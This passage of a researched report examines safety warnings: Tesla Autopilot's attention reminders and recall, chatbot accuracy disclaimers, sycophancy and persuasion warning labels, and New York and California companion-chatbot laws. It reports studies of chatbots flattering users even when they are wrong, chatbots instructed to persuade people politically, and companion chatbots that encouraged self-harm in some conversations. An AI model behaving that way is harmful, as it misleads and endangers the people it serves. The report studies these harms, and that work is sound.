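In the letter, NHTSA asked for much of what a proper evaluation needs: weekly mileage with and without the remedy, counts of warnings and suspensions, results of tests with human participants, and any predictions of how many crashes each change would prevent. The public cannot see the answers, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) shows that Tesla requested confidential treatment for its entire first response. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) gave the company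 until 28 August 2024 to answer the remaining questions. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion since.

Tom's Guide reported in January 2026 that Tesla would no longer offer Autopilot with new cars in the United States and Canada, and would require a subscription for one of Autopilot's main functions. This does not fix the cars already on the road. NHTSA has also begun to examine warnings in Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which still requires supervision. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) covers possible traffic violations and whether the system adequately warns the driver about what it is going to do. According to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*, another investigation, which covers more than three million cars, is examining how well the system detects poor visibility and warns the driver.

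High completion rates can be misleading for redesigns too. In 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into a software update meant to stop Waymo's driverless cars from passing stopped school buses. Waymo had updated every affected vehicle by 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents investigators identified happened later. The cars had no driver to remind, so the remedy had to change how they drove, and it still needed checking on the road.

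### How new drivers adapted to the reminders

In a study by Mueller and colleagues, drivers responded to almost every reminder. The researchers, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), analysed the behaviour of 14 volunteers who were new to partial automation and each drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month. Cameras recorded where the drivers looked, where their hands were and what else they were doing.

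The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. That is far more often than most Chrome users saw certificate warnings.

| Week | Initial reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of reminders that ended at the initial stage rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to respond before the alerts escalated. But they also paid less attention around the reminders. From ten seconds before each initial reminder to ten seconds after it ended, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month. The shares spent looking away from the road and doing something unrelated to driving each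 rose by nine points. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

These figures cover only the time around reminders, so drivers could have been more attentive during the rest of the trip. But the number of reminders makes it unlikely that the choice of moments explains the whole change. Drivers had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts in the first week and 43% in the fourth. Combined with the rates in the table, this implies that alerts with both hands off the wheel rose from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles.

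The drivers kept noticing the reminders and learned exactly what would end them, which is different from habituation. Habituated drivers would have taken longer to react, and more of their reminders would have escalated. These drivers put their hands back on the wheel about as quickly in the fourth week as in the first, and initial reminders became slightly shorter. Drivers were rewarded for moving the wheel slightly, because this ended an annoying reminder whether or not they had looked at the road.

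The reminder passed every stage of the C-HIP model and led to the action it requested, but that action was only loosely connected to safety. About 98% of the reminders ended without escalating, which a maker could report as an excellent adherence rate. Changing the reminder's appearance, which helped in the app-store experiment, would not solve this problem, and the recall's larger text would help only drivers who had missed the alert.

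The sensor also failed to detect some hands that were on the wheel. In about half of the initial reminders for which the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel. Those drivers were doing what Tesla required, but not turning the wheel hard enough for the sensor to detect it. The reminders could also distract drivers. They looked at the road 77% of the time just before an initial reminder but only 56% of the time during it, mainly because they were looking at the car's display.

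The lockouts may have helped, and Mueller and colleagues think they deter drivers who repeatedly stop paying attention. In other research by the same team, drivers found reminders only mildly annoying but strongly disliked losing access to the system, which would explain why they learned to avoid escalation. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so the decline mostly reflects that driver's behavior.

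The study was further limited by its lack of a comparison group, by drivers who were new to both the car and Autopilot, and by software that predated the recall. It also did not measure crashes. Long lapses of attention are more dangerous than short ones, so fewer escalations could have reduced the risk. However, IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the attentive periods between them are worth little.

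IIHS researchers found similar behaviour in a parallel study of 29 people who drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Drivers ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more when the car's partial automation, Pilot Assist, was on than when it was off. Two groups of drivers became more distracted during the month. A third group, whose cars had updated attention reminders, did not, but its drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The researchers could not credit the update with preventing a further rise, because they had also changed how they recruited drivers.

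### Tesla's case and its crash rates

Tesla mainly argues that the driver is responsible. Its recall report describes the drivers at risk as people who misuse the feature by failing to stay in charge of the car, and on its page for owners, Tesla answers "Yes" to whether the car is safe to drive. The argument has some merit, since Tesla tells drivers what to do, most driving with the system does not end in a crash, and some people will misuse any product.

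Telling drivers that they are responsible does not keep them attentive, and NHTSA found drivers' misuse of Autopilot foreseeable. The risk also falls on people who never agreed to supervise the system. In March 2023, a Tesla travelling at highway speed in North Carolina seriously injured a child who was getting off a school bus. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the child or reduced the severity of the crash. At least one jury has since held Tesla partly responsible for a crash involving Autopilot.

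Tesla also publishes crash rates for driving with and without Autopilot, usually as miles driven per crash in which an airbag or similar device fired. NHTSA said these figures leave out many crashes. Tesla largely learns of crashes through signals its cars send when such a device fires, and an airbag fired in only 18% of crashes reported to the police in 2021. A car may also fail to send the signal if it has no mobile connection or the crash damages its antenna. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had not reported to the company.

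Counting only airbag crashes does not make Autopilot look safer, as long as Tesla counts the same way for driving without it. Road type is a bigger problem. Drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways, which Mueller and colleagues note have the lowest fatal crash rates of any driving environment. A lower crash rate with Autopilot could therefore be due to the roads, so a fair comparison would have to use similar roads and conditions.

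The reporting system could also make Tesla look worse than its competitors, because most other makers rely on customers to report crashes. NHTSA accepted that crash counts were not directly comparable and wrote that it had not relied on them alone. It also examined individual crashes, including how long the hazard was visible and whether the driver reacted. Even if accurate data had shown that Autopilot was safer on average than unaided driving, there could still have been a pattern of crashes that better controls would prevent.

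The argument over figures continued in 2026, when Senator Markey's office sent a letter questioning Tesla's claim of "85% less crashes," which was based on a revised method. The letter also cited a California judge's December 2025 ruling that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively.

### What critics would change

Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Krisher that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy". He especially criticized a fix that owners had to turn on themselves. Making the single-pull setting permanent would address that objection without new hardware.

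Safety advocates have long worried about Autopilot's use on roads with crossing traffic. Blocking it there would protect even drivers who ignore or misunderstand every reminder, because Autopilot could not be on where they need to watch for traffic lights. Some drivers would lose a feature they like, and the car would have to identify these roads reliably. NHTSA's comparison with other makers also suggests letting drivers steer without switching Autopilot off and giving it a name that does not imply the car can drive itself.

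Mueller and colleagues propose starting reminders earlier, escalating them faster and adapting them to each driver. A driver who triggers many reminders in one trip would face stronger measures sooner, even after responding promptly to each one. This would address the pattern in their study more directly than larger text, although they note that the approach still needs testing.

Cameras that track a driver's eyes measure attention more directly than sensors that detect force on the steering wheel, but the measure is still indirect. Sunglasses and darkness often prevented even the researchers from determining where a driver was looking. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Krisher that drivers can keep their eyes on the road while their minds are elsewhere. Cummings argued that the driver's brain has too little to do once a car has taken over the steering,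 and that no monitoring technology can force a person to pay attention.

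## Disclaimers that a chatbot can make mistakes

The disclaimer near ChatGPT's text box reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." It is the same whether an answer is correct or invented. A chatbot's maker usually cannot tell whether users follow this advice, because people check answers in another browser tab, in a book or by asking a colleague. A Tesla, by contrast, can crudely measure whether the driver has responded to a reminder.

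### What a fixed line can tell the user

Like any notice that appears on every use, the disclaimer has a precision equal to the base rate of errors. If a chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong, then one in ten answers shown with the disclaimer is wrong, so the disclaimer gives users no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

By contrast, even a mediocre marker that appears under only some answers helps people decide which answers to check. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a marker that flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones would flag 60 wrong answers and 90 correct ones. A flagged answer would be wrong 40% of the time, and an unflagged one about 5% of the time. A user with time to check 150 answers would find 60 errors by checking the flagged ones, but only about 15 by picking answers at random.

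A fixed disclaimer may correct a newcomer's belief that chatbots are always right, or remind someone who knows better, but it does not necessarily change what people do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people handle false statements from AI systems. It distinguishes scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). General warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to introduce, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects in the studies reviewed. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few directly measured scepticism or verification. When a warning fails, researchers therefore often cannot tell whether users never became sceptical or became sceptical but did not check.

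### The trial with medical students

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short cases, each written to fit either of two diagnoses, and chose a diagnosis for each case. The students then read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other diagnosis, and they could change their answer. A randomly chosen group saw the warning displayed prominently with the feedback.

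Students changed 15.3% of their diagnoses without the warning and 15.9% with it. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 would mean no effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. From a starting point of 15.3%, the ends of that interval correspond to rates of roughly 8% and 32%. The trial is therefore compatible with a warning that halves the influence of the advice or doubles it, so the word "fail" in the paper's title is more definite than the data support.

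The students were also unusually hard to persuade. Psychologists measure how far people move towards an adviser's opinion on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. The students averaged 0.15, half the 0.30 average in an earlier meta-analysis. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning could hardly reduce it further. People who trust a chatbot more might respond differently to a warning.

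The procedure may have contributed to this resistance, because students had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the advice, which is known to reduce reliance on AI. Each case also fitted both diagnoses, so a student who switched had not accepted a wrong answer. The trial measured how much advice students took, so it can't show whether the warning helps people reject bad advice while still accepting good advice.

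Among students who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others. This difference could be a sign of closer thinking, but it just missed statistical significance. The trial did not test repeated exposure, whereas real users see the warning in small print every day for months. The phone experiment described earlier gives little reason to expect the warning to work better under those conditions.

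### Warnings about flattery

A chatbot can mislead people without stating a false fact, for instance through sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Some legislators have proposed warning labels as a remedy, and Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested several in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*.

The researchers had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that they had instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. A control group saw no label, while the others saw a banner above the chat for all eight turns. One banner disclosed only that the chatbot was an AI and had no detectable effect on anything they measured. Another added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest version also stated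 that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives the effects of the two explicit labels, as differences from the control group in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Sycophancy label | Label that also stated the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
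| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The changes in trust, objectivity and likelihood of return were statistically significant, but those in the last two rows, which show whether the flattery affected how people saw their own conduct, were not. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues conclude that labels change what people think of the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence, and so may give a false sense of protection.

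The effects on perception are well supported but small. It is less certain that the labels left influence unchanged. Before the experiment, the researchers chose 0.15 as the smallest effect they cared about. For the belief that one was in the right, the confidence intervals of the two explicit labels extend to −0.19 and −0.20, so a reduction of 0.15 remains possible. The estimates of −0.08 and −0.09 are also close to the −0.11 for perceived objectivity. The results for repairing the conflict are more certain, since the interval for the strongest label excludes any improvement above 0.09. Overall, there is stronger evidence that the labels did very little than that they changed perception but not influence.

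Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues also cite *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026), in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused in political discussions.

One possible reason is that flattery works through feelings. Neither explicit label made people feel less understood, validated or cared for, and earlier research on flattery between people suggests it works even on those who recognise it as insincere. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it is flattering them. Finally, to act on the label, users have to conclude that they were wrong, which is much harder than concluding that the chatbot was wrong.

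The flattery in this experiment came from written instructions, so the chatbot's maker could have removed much of the hazard without retraining. In commercial products, some flattery comes from training, but a maker can still change the instructions. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest having the chatbot present several perspectives, or ask questions that help users reason through a situation before it takes their side.

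Even a perfectly rational user needs evidence to act on a warning about flattery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who know that a chatbot may be sycophantic but not how sycophantic it is. With each reply, they update their beliefs about both the subject and the chatbot. They quickly detect extreme sycophancy, because the chatbot's replies match whatever they have just written, and they grow sceptical. They then learn little about the subject, since they have no reliable source. The protection therefore depends on the flattery being blatant enough to detect, and real users are worse at this inference than simulated ones.

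A warning that made people ignore chatbots altogether would not necessarily help either. In an experiment described in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the standard chatbot was measurably sycophantic, yet talking to it drew people's choices closer together on average and made them more accurate where there was a correct answer. A more sycophantic version weakened the convergence, so flattery had an effect, but the useful information in the advice outweighed it. The paper mentions politics and conflict between groups as possible exceptions.

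### A warning that did reduce influence

A warning has worked against political persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their view on a political question, talked to a chatbot instructed to change it, and gave their view again. Before the conversation, some read a short warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side of an issue.

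The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval, 37% to 60%). Its effect was clear in the larger experiment, on housing policy. In the smaller one, which covered 15 political topics, the general warning's effect fell just short of statistical significance. A version that also disclosed which way the chatbot would argue had a barely significant effect, but the two versions did not differ significantly. On a 100-point scale, people without the warning moved by an average of about eight points, and the pooled reduction was about two points, or roughly a quarter. These averages weight the two experiments differently, so their ratio need not match the 48%, but the gap is a reason to treat the 48% as approximate.

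The political warning reduced the chatbot's influence but had no significant effect on general trust in AI, while the sycophancy labels reduced trust but had no clear effect on influence. Orchinik and Rand base their warning on the theory that people resist once they recognise an intention to persuade them. The direction of the argument probably matters too, because the political chatbot nearly always argued against what participants already believed. Resisting it meant keeping their opinion, whereas the sycophantic chatbot told people what they wanted to hear.

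The political warning was also true every time, because each participant who read it then talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. On a commercial chatbot, the same text would appear above millions of requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas, and it would be true only in the conversations where somebody had set the chatbot up to manipulate. Participants saw the warning once, just before the conversation it concerned, so the experiments don't show what effect it would have the hundredth time. They do show that a brief text can change behaviour when it names a specific motive, appears just before the risk and requires nothing difficult of the reader.

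### The disappearing medical disclaimer

Chatbots have also put disclaimers inside their answers, such as a statement that they are an AI and not qualified to give medical advice. Because these disclaimers appear in only some answers, they could in principle mark the risky ones. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often they appeared. Between February and April 2025, they asked 17 language models released since 2022 a set of 500 medical questions based on common internet searches, three times each.

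The only model from 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Comparing years is slightly misleading because each year's group contains different companies, but the rate also fell among OpenAI's own models, from 16.5% for GPT-4 to 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5.

The researchers also showed image-reading models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions, and report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not match their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to 69% of its answers about chest X-rays and more than a quarter of its answers about the other images. The other three 2025 models almost never added them, but the average across all four is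 still about 10%. So disclaimers on images also declined, but they had not disappeared from every model.

Sharma and colleagues regard the decline as the loss of a safeguard. They argue that chatbots sound increasingly authoritative and that users may mistake a fluent answer for one a clinician has approved. They want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the question is.

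Disclaimers may have become rarer as they became less necessary. For images, models with higher diagnostic accuracy tended to include fewer of them (a correlation of −.64). The count also left out advice to see a doctor, because that does not state the model's own limits. Such advice is a concrete instruction, the kind of message that had the stronger effect on behaviour in Purmehdi's meta-analysis. Users may therefore have lost nothing if newer models replaced "I am not a doctor" with advice to see one.

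Newer models are both more accurate and less likely to include disclaimers, so the study's correlation between the two does not show that one caused the other. A more accurate model also does not necessarily lead its users to more accurate conclusions. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which members of the public used leading language models to identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it. The participants did worse than the models did alone, and no better than people using their usual resources.

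The old disclaimers did not consistently appear where mistakes were most dangerous. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can kill. Image models included them more often for high-risk images than for low-risk ones. To be informative, disclaimers would have to be more common on wrong answers than on right ones, but Sharma and colleagues did not test whether they were.

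Regulators may find it more awkward that nobody outside the companies knows why the disclaimers disappeared. Companies do not publish enough about their models for researchers to trace the change to a particular decision. A model-generated warning can disappear with the next version, much as Tesla changed the sensitivity of its monitoring after the recall. A regulator who accepts such a warning as a remedy has to keep measuring how often it appears.

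### Marking the doubtful passage

A fixed disclaimer doesn't show which parts of an answer may be wrong, so an obvious improvement is to mark them. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each. Software can colour the low-probability tokens without any change to the model. Spatharioti and colleagues tried this with people who used an AI search tool to choose a car. People tended to accept the tool's wrong figures, but colouring the figures by the model's confidence helped them spot the errors and choose more accurately.

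Colouring uncertain text works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* that poor calibration, a mismatch between a model's expressed confidence and its accuracy, undermines all measures of this kind. If readers take the absence of colour as approval, an unmarked false statement could be worse than the same statement in an answer with no colouring at all. Blanchard and colleagues also doubt that organisations will readily highlight the weak points in their own chatbot's answers.

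Unlike a disclaimer, a link to a source gives users evidence that makes an answer easier to check. In the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, users relied less on wrong answers when they saw source citations or noticeable inconsistencies, whereas explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. An explanation can make an answer feel complete, and as Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, it can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer.

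Makers may know which subjects a chatbot is unreliable on even if they cannot tell which individual answers are doubtful. Cabrera and colleagues gave people short descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail, and people became better at catching its errors in three kinds of task. For a lawyer, "this chatbot often invents case citations" is more useful than "this chatbot can make mistakes", and it is just as easy to display. But users still have to read the warning, and the maker has to update it whenever a new version fails in new areas.

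### Stating uncertainty in words

A chatbot can also word the answer itself to express doubt. In an experiment with about 400 people, Kim and colleagues (2024) had an AI search tool answer medical questions, sometimes wrongly. When an answer began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered the questions more accurately. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

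Users can act on a phrase like "I'm not sure" only if it appears in some replies and not others. If a chatbot opens every reply with it, the phrase becomes another fixed disclaimer. A chatbot that hedges on correct answers makes people reject them. This problem is easy to overlook because studies of overreliance count only the bad answers people accept.

Suppose an AI system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, while its user would get 60 right alone. A user who always follows the system gets 80 right. Suppose a vague warning then makes the user reject 20 answers at random and rely on their own judgment instead. Of the rejected answers, 16 were correct and four were wrong. The user gets 64 right by following the other 80 answers and 12 right alone, for a total of 76. The user now accepts 16 wrong answers instead of 20, so overreliance has fallen by a fifth, but the user also gets four fewer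 questions right.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate quantities in pictures. Participants answered alone, saw a language model's advice, and answered again. The advice came with a disclaimer, with uncertain parts highlighted, or in a form that left people to work out the final answer. These measures reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at telling when to follow the advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after deciding wrongly.

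### Making users answer first

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's answer is one of several cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick acceptance and prompt people to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) brought the idea from medicine to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient they would replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some people had to choose before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they asked.

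People in these groups still accepted some wrong suggestions, but fewer than people who saw only a suggestion with an explanation. Participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was also smaller for people who are less fond of effortful thinking, and they may need the help most.

Later work has found another weakness, which is that people who write their own answer first may not compare it with the AI's. Ashktorab and colleagues gave 34 people an AI assistant for writing answers based on a document, and the assistant's text sometimes contained false information. Some participants had to write their own answer before they saw the assistant's. Many then added the AI's text to the end of their own correct answer, even when the two contradicted each other.

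The extra time is harder to avoid. If a person consults the chatbot 20 times a day and spends five minutes writing their own answer first, the method adds an hour and 40 minutes. People use chatbots largely to save that time. The method makes more sense for a diagnosis or a legal judgment, where a professional would form a view anyway, than for looking up a recipe. Liu and colleagues also list extra mental effort and too little reliance on AI among the risks of cognitive forcing.

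The researchers would rather intervene only when someone's behaviour suggests overreliance. They recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a language model to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip, after planting plausible errors in the model's answers. People whose final work contained more of the errors tended to skip the task instructions, paste whole sections and return repeatedly to the model's replies. Those who avoided the errors read the task carefully and edited what they pasted. Some people who relied heavily on the model hesitated over an answer and questioned the model further, but still accepted the misinformation.

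A product could interrupt users when it detects such signs, for example when someone copies an entire answer seconds after it appears. These prompts would be rarer and probably more precise than a fixed disclaimer. But the study shows only that these habits go together with overreliance, not that interrupting them prevents it, and pasting a correct answer whole is sensible. The maker would also have to monitor users closely.

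### Apple's news summaries

In the winter of 2024–25, Apple had to choose between labelling errors and removing the feature that produced them. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for phones and computers, condensed multiple notifications into a line or two. In December 2024 the BBC complained that a summary of its news alerts contained the false claim that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. In January, before Luke Littler had played the final of the world darts championship, another summary described him as the winner. The summaries appeared under the BBC's name, so readers had reason to think the BBC had made the mistakes.

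Apple first promised an update that would make it clearer when text was an AI summary. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders objected that this merely passed responsibility to users, who would have to work out whether the news was true. Later in January, Apple switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps in its iOS 18.3 update. It kept summaries for other apps but italicized them to distinguish them from ordinary notifications.

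Switching the feature off did unusually little harm here because the phone already had the publisher's own headline and could display that. Users lost a convenience but no information. A chatbot's maker has no such text to show instead when it doubts an answer.

Apple brought back news summaries with iOS 26 in September 2025. This time it asked users whether they wanted them, and warned on the same screen that summarising might change the meaning of a headline and that users should verify the information. Asking first keeps the feature away from people who don't want it. Those who accept see a general warning when they turn it on, but when a summary appears on the lock screen weeks later, they can check its accuracy only by opening the notifications it was meant to save them from reading.

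## Reminders in companion chatbots

Companion chatbots such as Replika, Nomi and Character.AI are designed to act as friends, mentors or romantic partners. Lawmakers have focused mainly on reminders that the user is not talking to a human and reminders to take a break. Unlike an accuracy disclaimer, which concerns a single answer, these reminders concern the user's relationship with the chatbot.

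Replika's website has advertised "The AI companion who cares". *Beyond humanism* points out that users know they are talking to a computer but can still feel that it is "someone". General-purpose chatbots can have the same effect. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, cites a British survey of teenagers in which ChatGPT was by far the most popular companion. It also cites a Pew survey in which 14% of American adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support.

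### The harms behind the laws

Legislators acted in response to the suicides of several teenagers who had confided in chatbots and to reports of users becoming dependent on a chatbot or losing touch with reality. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that a user can lose touch with reality when the chatbot's tendencies and the user's own biases reinforce each other over a long exchange. In their account, a false belief hardens while the user feels closer to the chatbot and withdraws from other people.

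JCOTS describes a 2026 study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that long chatbot use had seriously harmed them. When they mentioned suicidal thoughts, the chatbot argued against self-harm in only 56.4% of cases and encouraged or assisted it in nearly 10%. Because the researchers chose people who reported harm, these figures do not show how common such conversations are. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes an experiment that avoids this problem, in which researchers sent more than 1,000 messages from imagined users in crisis to five companion apps and rated over half of the replies unhelpful or risky.

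Reminders cannot improve those replies. The case for break reminders is instead that longer conversations seem to make delusions more likely and can weaken a chatbot's built-in safeguards. The evidence for this link is mostly correlational, and people who are already unwell may talk for longer. Dependence also tends to build up over weeks, so interrupting a single long session would not necessarily prevent it. In one six-month study, people who began by using a chatbot for tasks often drifted into a more intimate relationship with it.

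### What New York and California require

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and protects users of any age. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires the operator to notify users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The enacted section does not require the notice to describe the companion as unable to feel human emotion, although some accounts of the law include that requirement.

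The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, mainly protects minors. The table compares the two laws as enacted in 2025.

| | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets regular reminders | Every user | Users the operator knows are minors |
| Content | The user is not communicating with a human | Take a break; the chatbot is artificial and not human |
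| Timing | At the start, and at least every three hours | At least every three hours |
| Suicide and self-harm | Detect expressions of either and refer the user to crisis services | Prevent the chatbot from producing such content, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services |
| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures to keep it from minors |

In California, operators must tell an adult that a companion chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake it for a human. They must also tell all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

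The crisis duties go further than the reminders. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires operators to look for signs of danger and respond with a referral, which is still a message but appears when it is relevant. California's SB 243 includes a duty to prevent harmful content, which applies to what the chatbot writes. Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

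Neither law defines when an interaction stops "continuing". Suppose a 15-year-old in California talks to a companion for two and a half hours every evening. That adds up to 17.5 hours a week, but no session lasts long enough to trigger a break reminder. The same teenager in New York would see one notice each evening, or about 70 in ten weeks. After seeing an unchanging warning about that many times, students in the app-store experiment heeded it far less often than at the start. The comparison is loose because the students had to reject an app, while New York's notice does not ask the user to do anything.

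How a law defines companion chatbots matters as much as when it requires reminders. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue on personal matters. A system must do all three, and the law excludes products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. An operator could argue that its general-purpose chatbot falls outside the law, even if many people use it as a companion. California's definition is broader in one respect because it covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs.

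In mid-2025, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a version of SB 243 that would have required reminders for every user. That version would also have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps people coming back. The final law omits this rule about product design and requires reminders only for minors. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after industry representatives won substantial changes.

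### From reminders to design rules in 2026

States considered about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed laws by the end of July. Several states modelled their proposals on SB 243, so regular notices that a chatbot is not human became a standard provision. Two Virginia bills called for a pop-up every 30 minutes, while JCOTS recommends a break reminder every two hours for users of all ages. The sixfold difference between the shortest and longest intervals suggests that legislators are guessing how often reminders should appear.

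Congress had not passed a chatbot law by August, but JCOTS lists several bills. The KIDS Act, which passed the House, would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to remind minors after three hours to take a break. The SAFE BOTs Act would require similar reminders and fund a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, but it would block state laws on the same matters. The GUARD Act would prohibit minors from using AI companions and require operators to verify users' ages.

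California went further on 10 September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The law, which OpenAI supported, amends the section of SB 243 that contains the reminder duty. It sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

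Unlike a break reminder, a time limit that a child cannot dismiss does not depend on the child's willingness to leave. The duty to alert parents also involves someone who can act when the child will not.

New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), was signed on 28 October 2026. From 1 January 2027, it prohibits 12 kinds of feature in companion chatbots used by minors. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human or has human emotions, imply a personal relationship, flatter the minor, or encourage secrecy. It also may not bring up health or personal matters that the minor disclosed more than 12 hours earlier. Each violation can cost up to $25,000.

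This law requires operators to stop companions from declaring love to minors. The 2025 law allowed a companion to tell a 14-year-old that it loved them, provided that a notice appeared after three hours stating that it was not human. Under the new law, the restricted version is the default, and an operator can offer the prohibited features only after determining by a permitted method that the user is an adult. A user's own statement that they are over 18 is not enough. The law also applies to most general-purpose chatbots, because its definition covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, with exceptions for tools that cannot go beyond a narrow purpose.

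The new law is harder to apply than a reminder requirement. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of its categories are broad or undefined (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). It is unclear, for example, when friendly encouragement becomes flattery. An inspector can verify in minutes that a notice appears every three hours, but checking for flattery means judging many conversations. Adults keep only the 2025 protections, which the new law leaves in place.

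### What the companies changed

Companies started adding reminders before the laws required them. In late 2024 Character.AI introduced a notice for users who had spent an hour in one session, and in August 2025 OpenAI began suggesting breaks during long ChatGPT sessions. Google shows users under 18 periodic reminders that its chatbot is not human.

Some of these companies then took stronger steps. In 2025 Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat and moved their accounts to a more restrictive model. OpenAI now uses a model to estimate from users' behaviour whether they are under 18, and gives those it identifies as minors a restricted version of ChatGPT. Google blocks its chatbot from acting as a companion to minors.

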